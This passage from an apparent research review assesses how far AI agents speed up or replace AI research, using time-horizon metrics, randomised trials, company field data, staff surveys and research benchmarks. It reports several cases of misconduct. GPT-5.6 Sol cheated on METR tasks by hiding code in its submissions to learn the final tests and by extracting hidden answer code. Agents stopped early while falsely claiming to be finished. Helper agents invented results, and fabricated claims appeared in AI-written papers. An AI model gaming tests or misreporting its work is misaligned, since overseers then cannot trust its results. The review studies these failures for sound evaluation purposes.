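The time horizon also depends heavily on the 80% standard, because success rates in OpenAI's data fall slowly as tasks get longer. In October, agents still completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon must be around two hours, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. The two-hour figure is more useful if an automated test catches the failures, since the laboratory can run the agent again. If nobody will discover a failure for months, even an 80% success rate is much too low.

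A short horizon also doesn't mean that people have to do the rest of the work. If one researcher can keep eight agents working by answering a question from each of them every 15 minutes, she may produce as much as a small team used to, and the laboratory would still need her but might not need the team. Naam's figures are better evidence that agents won't design their own successors than that engineers will keep their jobs.

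Naam does argue mainly about such agents. He calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which uses the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported, less than a doubling would be enough. Naam may be too pessimistic, or Anthropic's staff may have greatly overestimated their productivity gains.

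### What laboratories could measure instead

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has proposed measures that would give better evidence of whether AI is replacing human work. One is how researchers divide their time. If researchers spend 50% of their hours on code in one year and 10% two years later, they have handed over most of the coding. If they spend the freed hours choosing experiments, the company can see where the new bottleneck is. A record that began before agents were common would also let economists estimate p in Amdahl's law, the share of the original work time spent on tasks that AI speeds up.

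Another of GovAI's measures is capital's share of research spending, the part that goes to computing power and other equipment rather than people. Suppose a team spends $5 million a year on pay and $5 million on computing, so capital's share is 50%. If the team later halves its payroll, spends $7.5 million on computing and gets as much done, capital's share rises to 75%, and computers now do work that the company used to pay people to do.

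The share can rise just as fast when a laboratory keeps all its researchers and buys chips for larger experiments. To show whether agents are replacing researchers, the laboratory would have to publish separate figures for the computing power used by agents and by experiments, alongside its wage bill. OpenAI already tracks how much its researchers spend on agents, and Anthropic has published how it divides its computing power between safety work and other research, so both companies could probably produce these figures from existing records.

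## Trials, field studies and surveys of programmers

A laboratory's records show what its engineers did with agents, but not what the same people would have done without them. If a team merges twice as many changes this year as last, agents may be the reason, but the team may also have moved to a newer product where the work is easier, or started splitting its work into smaller pieces. To find out how much AI contributed, researchers have to compare the team with people who did similar work without it.

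The most reliable way to measure how much AI helps programmers is to randomly assign when they may use it, as in a drug trial. If developers won't accept that, researchers can compare people who started using AI at different times. Asking programmers how much AI helps them is the cheapest method and the least reliable. Most of the trials and field studies took place outside the AI laboratories. They are better designed than the studies behind the laboratories' own figures, but they cover other engineers, who often used older models.

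### METR's trial in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had over a million lines of code. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they chose, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

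Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers listed their tasks before random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting one task into several. They could ignore AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, so they must have often misjudged when it would help.

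Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these are specific to the setting. Someone who has worked on a large project for five years knows much about it that an AI model doesn't, and these projects had very high standards for new code. A senior engineer at an AI laboratory is in a similar position, but a new employee or someone starting a new project isn't.

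The slowdown is out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since then. The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed matters more today, because much of the evidence from inside the laboratories comes from staff estimates of their own productivity.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, supplying more than 800 tasks in total. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

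METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

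A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of that time. She also has two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with AI. If she submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67%.

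The larger figure may be wrong, because without AI she might never have spent 40 hours on the last two tasks. In that case, AI saved her less than two hours on work she would have done anyway, and she spent four hours on two extra tasks. Whether AI made her three times as productive or only slightly more productive depends on how much those two tasks are worth.

Agents also make time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Another developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers' refusals to work without AI suggest that they find agents very useful, but developers in early 2025 also thought AI was helping them.

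METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. It has also tried to estimate time savings without a comparison group. METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate that seven of its technical staff finished their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their uplift and expects the true figure to be substantially lower. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors made to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. This also gives an upper bound on uplift, because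 without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

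The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a rise of 36% (30/22), not 50%. By this method, AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026.

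That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who haven't started yet, give average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of AI. They are more confident that AI helped than they are about the size of the gain.

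The gain was only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and it took about nine months to reach a doubling. Developers may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved, since three major new Claude models came out during the study. The researchers couldn't separate these two explanations. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

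A public target also tempts developers to inflate their pull request counts, for example by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and some may have repaired mistakes made by AI, but the researchers lacked the data to check.

AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed people down in mature projects, although the newer projects also used more modern technology. Seniority mattered much less than the age of the project. Senior engineers gained at least as much as junior ones, unlike in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support, where the tool barely helped the best workers. AI probably helps experienced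 programmers by saving them time on work they already know how to do, because if it mostly passed on what experts already know, it should have helped them least.

Reviewers could not keep up, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that developers later undid. The steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality because AI increasingly does the checking. The low rate of reversals is better evidence, but it could miss working code that will be hard to maintain later.

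Public AI projects show signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the data by contributor eliminates this gap. For contributors classed as operators of whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than that of others in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents explain only part of the difference.

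### From written code to finished software

Code in a pull request has to go through further steps before it becomes part of a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output through these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many people who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

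| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a numbered version of the software that people can install. Before making one, somebody has to decide that the new features belong together, test them, write a list of changes and deal with whatever breaks. If agents write code many times faster but people do this work at their old speed, unreleased changes pile up, much as pull requests awaiting review did at the company in He and colleagues' study.

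Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In the CES formula with equal weights on people and AI, that elasticity means even unlimited AI labour could raise output by only 26%. This is only a rough illustration of how little extra code achieves when everything after it depends on people, because their model has several stages and different weights.

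The estimate relies on releases being a good measure of finished output, which is doubtful. A project that publishes a new version every month may put three times as much into each one, giving users more without increasing the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. This lack of growth in use matters less for a laboratory, whose internal tools don't have to compete for the public's attention. The need for people to test and approve changes applies to a laboratory much more directly.

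These results also cast doubt on estimates of productivity based on lines of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI hasn't sped up the rest of their work, a standard economic formula gives a productivity increase by a factor of 8^½, or 2.8. His final estimate is about 2.5, and he argues that it hardly changes if code and other work are complements instead of substitutes. Some of his colleagues dispute his conclusions.

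The same formula would give the GitHub developers an uplift of 17.3^½, or 4.2. Their pull requests rose only 2.5-fold and their releases 1.3-fold. Kwa assumes that people write extra code only as long as it is worth their time, and that a line is worth as much as it was before AI. He acknowledges that both assumptions could be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI roughly doubles the length of code that does the same job, Anthropic's eightfold rise amounts to a fourfold one, and the formula gives an uplift of 2.

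### What people estimate about themselves

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 50% on average, compared with 20% a year earlier. Merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when the company's engineers adopted Claude Code, which is roughly consistent with the respondents' estimate. But the answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to reply.

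Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of that Claude-assisted work, so about 16% of everything they did was extra. If their total output rose from 100 units to 150, about 126 of those units were work they would have done anyway, and their uplift on that work would be about 1.26 instead of 1.5. The extra work, such as interactive charts and more thorough documentation, is presumably worth something, but less than the work they would have chosen to do without Claude.

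Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was 4 times. The rise from 1.5 to 4 isn't a reliable trend, because the first figure is an average, the second is a median, and the surveys asked different groups different questions. The staff also had a much better model by then.

Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including some of its own staff, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. METR asked about value in three different ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

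Speed-up and uplift can differ a lot even if everybody answers honestly. Imagine a researcher who used to do four analyses in a 40-hour week. With AI, she does the same four in 20 hours and spends the other 20 on a dashboard that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 100 hours, so she reports a speed-up of 2.5. If the dashboard is as useful as one analysis, she has produced the value of five analyses instead of four, so her uplift is 1.25.

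METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been answering the question about speed. To prevent this, the March poll covered only projects people would have worked on anyway. But researchers can add many charts and tests to such projects, so the restriction solves only part of the problem.

Respondents also have to imagine how they would work without AI, and this gets harder every year. Some of Anthropic's engineers told interviewers that their coding skills were fading. An engineer whose skills have faded would be slower without AI now than she was in 2024, so her uplift can rise even if her output with AI stays the same. Her answer may correctly predict what would happen if AI disappeared tomorrow, but it exaggerates how much AI has added since 2024.

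The 2025 trial shows roughly how large such errors can be. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimated fourfold gain would actually be about 2.7-fold. They have far more experience with AI than those developers had, but they may feel more pressure to be enthusiastic about it.

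METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, possibly because they know about the trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the measures. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Whether AI could take the job

These trials and field studies measured uplift, and none tested whether a company could manage with fewer people. A study of substitution could give some teams an extra colleague and others the same money to spend on agents, then compare how much they get done. METR's survey came closest to measuring substitution. Respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answer was no higher than 2, and respondents were judging their own value.

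Anthropic has asked its staff about substitution more directly. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Their answers were the company's main evidence that the model could not automate research, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the answers gave little support for this conclusion.

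The lowest answer in the survey was "unlikely", meaning a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, even though Anthropic would have had good reason to worry. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help decide whether the model needed a stricter safety classification, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

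Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers suggested low risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them had never given a direct answer. METR (2026) recommends its original review, which treats this as a significant fault. The updated version omits it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

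METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. It also objected to treating the full replacement of researchers as the only danger, since progress might speed up enormously while people still chose the direction of research.

The software company that doubled its output offers some evidence on jobs, although He and colleagues didn't study hiring. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level in total and 2.09 times per active developer, so the number of people writing code must have grown by about half, including some managers who had returned to programming. The company evidently used its extra productivity to build more software rather than employ fewer programmers, at least until April 2026.

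AI did replace some of the human work of reviewing code at the company. If people had still reviewed 89% of the changes, they would have reviewed about 30% more changes than they did. The company used AI instead of hiring more reviewers or asking its engineers to spend more time on review. This could happen without any reviewer losing a job, so it would not show up in a count of layoffs.

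## Research tasks and whole projects given to agents

Uplift studies measure people working with AI, so they can't show what an agent would achieve alone. To test that, researchers give agents a piece of research to do on their own. In most of these tests, a person decides beforehand what to study and how to score the result, but in a few recent ones the agent decides much of that itself.

### Agents against experts

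RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. Human experts and agents compete on them under the same time limits. According to *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), most of the problems come with a scoring function, a program that measures exactly how good the current solution is.

Agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts when both had little time and worse when both had a lot, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Starace and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, with people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning on replicating published papers. The model took an early lead, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. The people may have started slowly because they had to understand the paper first.

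Agents' disadvantage on longer attempts matters less when a scoring function can rank their solutions. A laboratory can start twenty agents, keep the best solution after two hours and start twenty more from that solution, so no single agent has to keep improving for days.

### Reproducing published research

Replication is a convenient test because the expected result is known. Its difficulty depends on what the agent starts with. CORE-Bench gives the agent the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, its only instructions are the notes that came with the code.

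*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark on which the best agent at the time solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. The best score at the hardest level was 21%. A model from late 2025 raised that to 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

Flaws in the benchmark caused part of the remaining gap. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the hardest tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer that the agent could read from an existing file without running anything. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in their corrected set. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex but 51% with another agent program, so a low score can also result from a poor choice of the software around the model.

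A perfect score on CORE-Bench is still a modest achievement. The tasks come from projects that somebody had already packaged and checked, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours work that is easy to reproduce. In some fields, more than half of computational results can't be reproduced even with the original data and code. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment with 20 real papers, and people worked about twice as fast with an agent as without one. That is probably an underestimate, because a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the person finished.

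PaperBench is much harder because the agent gets only the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code itself without looking at the original. The benchmark uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its authors to break the replication down into small requirements, 8,316 in total. Each requirement concerns whether the code is correct, whether it runs, or whether its results match the paper. An AI judge marks each one as met or not, and the score is a weighted share of those met.

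The best agent in the first tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, the best of three human attempts at each paper scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had run into a problem they couldn't solve. The agents' final programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of the twelve hours allowed.

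Progress since then looks slower than on CORE-Bench. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) reports scores of 30.5% and 33.7% for a system built for such work. The scores used a different grading setup and predate the strongest current models, so they may well understate what agents can do now.

A newer set of replication tasks, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), gives an agent 60 minutes and one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5, but neither came close to the maximum score. Every agent did worse on more recent papers, and papers on language models were among the hardest. This is discouraging for AI laboratories, whose researchers work on new ideas for language models. Agents may do worse on newer papers because the research is more complicated, or because models have learned more about older papers from their training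 data. An hour on one chip is also very little for this kind of research.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 34% on one benchmark and 100% on another gives little idea of how large a task an agent can handle. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale, the time they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who need two hours and eight hours give a task length of four. It runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of them from RE-Bench. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as:

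chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, 80% for a three-hour task and 20% for a 48-hour task.

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR pays are new to each task, so an agent with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in 12 hours. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier work.

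Time horizons have grown very fast. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The estimates don't seem to depend much on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

But METR is running out of long tasks. In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

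### Three values for one model

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts attempts that involved cheating.

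| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The values differ so much because few of the tasks are long enough to distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 100. If the model cheated on several of these long tasks, reclassifying those attempts shifts the whole curve. Excluding them removes most of the evidence about long tasks, so the resulting interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

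None of the three methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. A model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

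The lowest figure is probably the most relevant to a laboratory that wants to replace a researcher. An agent that copies the expected answer has not done the research, and new research has no expected answer to copy. An agent that looks for the easiest way to pass a test will instead find weaknesses in the test. The laboratory then needs people, or other agents it can trust, to check how the agent got each result.

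### Making training code 52 times faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

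Because speed-ups multiply, it is fairer to compare the results of 4 and 52 by counting doublings than by their ratio. The person doubled the speed twice, and Mythos Preview doubled it between five and six times. That is still a large lead, and it suggests that people no longer overtake agents on this kind of problem after a few hours, as they did on RE-Bench. However, a person with a week might do much better than 4.

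Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If Claude could make the code 52 times as fast, the original ran at less than 2% of the speed it could have reached. Engineers have already spent years on the code that trains frontier models, so there is probably much less left to gain. The comparisons between models, and between Claude and a person, are more informative because they all use the same starting code.

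The test measures only execution, because Anthropic supplied both the goal and the checks.

### Two unpublished papers

Research is harder to delegate when there isn't a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet and the paper's authors review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

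Kirgis and colleagues worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The first paper is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second is about building a detector that warns when new data have made a certain kind of model less accurate, but stays silent when the data have changed harmlessly. The papers' authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and helped choose budgets large enough for real progress.

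Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had a computer with internet access, $3,000 for its own use of AI, a separate budget for chips, and six days. It could call on other agents, including one that reviewed drafts in the style of the conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments, sent their drafts to outside AI reviewing services and collected the replies by email. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable.

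Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting typical words. A high count proved little, because the agent had trained the model on text full of such words.

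In the second project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "proof by example". He knew from experience that the signals it tried don't work, so the experimental results were right, but the agent's conclusion went far beyond what they showed. The agent also proposed a simpler detector, but Nguyen thought it copied earlier work, and it did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones.

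On the positive side, both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also considered one side result significant, namely that training a model to imitate the style of a misaligned AI had not made it give seriously misaligned answers.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. Human authors had worked on the questions for months and used far more computing power, and NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team also acknowledge that they are publicly sceptical that runaway self-improvement is near. A fairer test of replacement would give a researcher new to the question the same six days, and ask the reviewers to mark both papers without knowing which was which. But the agents finished with more than half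 of their AI budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain such low marks.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the choice of model or software was to blame. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It found the kind of real data that the first agent had lacked until the end, but its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. The team has not yet tested Fable 5, whose AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited.

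Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, and much of a laboratory's research is less open-ended than these projects were. Agents have beaten experts at several narrower tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. If most progress comes from many improvements of that kind, failing to write a NeurIPS paper is a minor weakness.

### The AI Scientist

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who didn't know where they came from. The best-known system is the AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The first version, released in 2024, needed a person to write a template for each experiment. The second version needed no templates. In 2025, three of its papers entered double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another large AI conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

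A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and its standards are usually lower. The meaning of one success in three also depends on how many papers the system wrote and who chose the three. If a person submits the best three of thirty papers and one is accepted, the success rate is one in thirty, and the person has judged which results are worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues raise this as a general problem, because papers are cheap to generate and a developer can report acceptances without mentioning the failures.

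Intology, another developer, reported that a paper by its system Zochi passed review for the main part of a 2025 conference on language research. That is a higher standard, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Peer review is also very noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer that submits a mediocre paper often enough will eventually have it accepted by chance.

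More recent attempts have reported better results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, published in September, reports that human reviewers judged papers by a system called ScientistTwo comparable to accepted conference papers. It argues that older failures are weak evidence about newer models, citing a rise in the best score on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. This is a good reason not to treat the two rejected papers as evidence of a lasting limit. However, the competitions are scored on a fixed metric, and rapid progress there doesn't guarantee equal progress in choosing what to study.

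### Where projects fail

Engineering is no longer the main obstacle in projects that fit on a few chips. Before the shadow evaluations, nine of the team's eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents solved every technical problem except the bug in their own software.

The projects went wrong at the design stage. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, when the first method it tried gave some encouraging results. Both agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so these weak tests eliminated the best ones first. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline.

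Agents are better at noticing a wrong number than a wrong approach. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. When a late experiment seemed to overturn the detector paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. But neither agent concluded from a long series of bad reviews that it should start again.

Other tests suggest that agents are poor judges of their own results. Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in their CORE-Bench answers. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. They were also no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so a person trying to find the wrong answers would have had to check them all.

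*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), published by UniPat AI in October, extends replication to fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, where a simulation can run without errors and still describe the wrong physical system. The evaluators rerun each agent's work from scratch and count only the evidence from that rerun. The ten agents tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged between 28% and 59% of the available marks, but the best one fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results. Agents often built and ran the simulations well but failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim.

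Having another AI check the work has limited benefit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that human reviewers have found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had already passed automated review. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers noticed most of the faults that the human experts criticized, including the hand-picked traits. But the AI reviewers listed these faults alongside many minor points, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

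If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, a laboratory could use their verdicts to decide when an agent should start again, or to train agents with better judgement. The shadow evaluations can't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues could test the same AI reviewers on the human authors' papers as well.

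## Tests of research judgement

The agents that wrote the two rejected papers could build almost anything, but they made poor choices about what to build. Researchers have begun to test judgement separately from execution, and it helps to split judgement into parts. Suppose a model's maths scores stop improving halfway through training. A researcher decides this is worth a week of her time (choosing a problem). She checks the data before the training code (choosing the next step) and expects the check to find little (predicting a result). When one change seems to help, she repeats the run before believing it, since scores vary by chance (knowing what to distrust). After four more failures, she gives up (deciding when to stop).

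Some parts of research judgement are much harder to test than others. A researcher learns by the evening whether the data were bad, but may never learn whether another problem would have been a better use of the week.

### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could choose a better next step than its own researchers had. It looked through Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

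Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, chance alone could move the 64% figure by about 8 percentage points either way.

The 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when she had chosen badly. A weaker chess player will often improve on the moves that lost a stronger player her games. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

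Suppose a share q of a researcher's decisions resemble the 129 moments and the rest resemble the 127. The model's choice is better more often than hers only if:

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.50

This gives q > 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. A researcher who went astray at two-thirds of her decisions would struggle to finish a project, so on these figures the model shouldn't replace her. It could still be a useful adviser if she consults it mainly when she is unsure.

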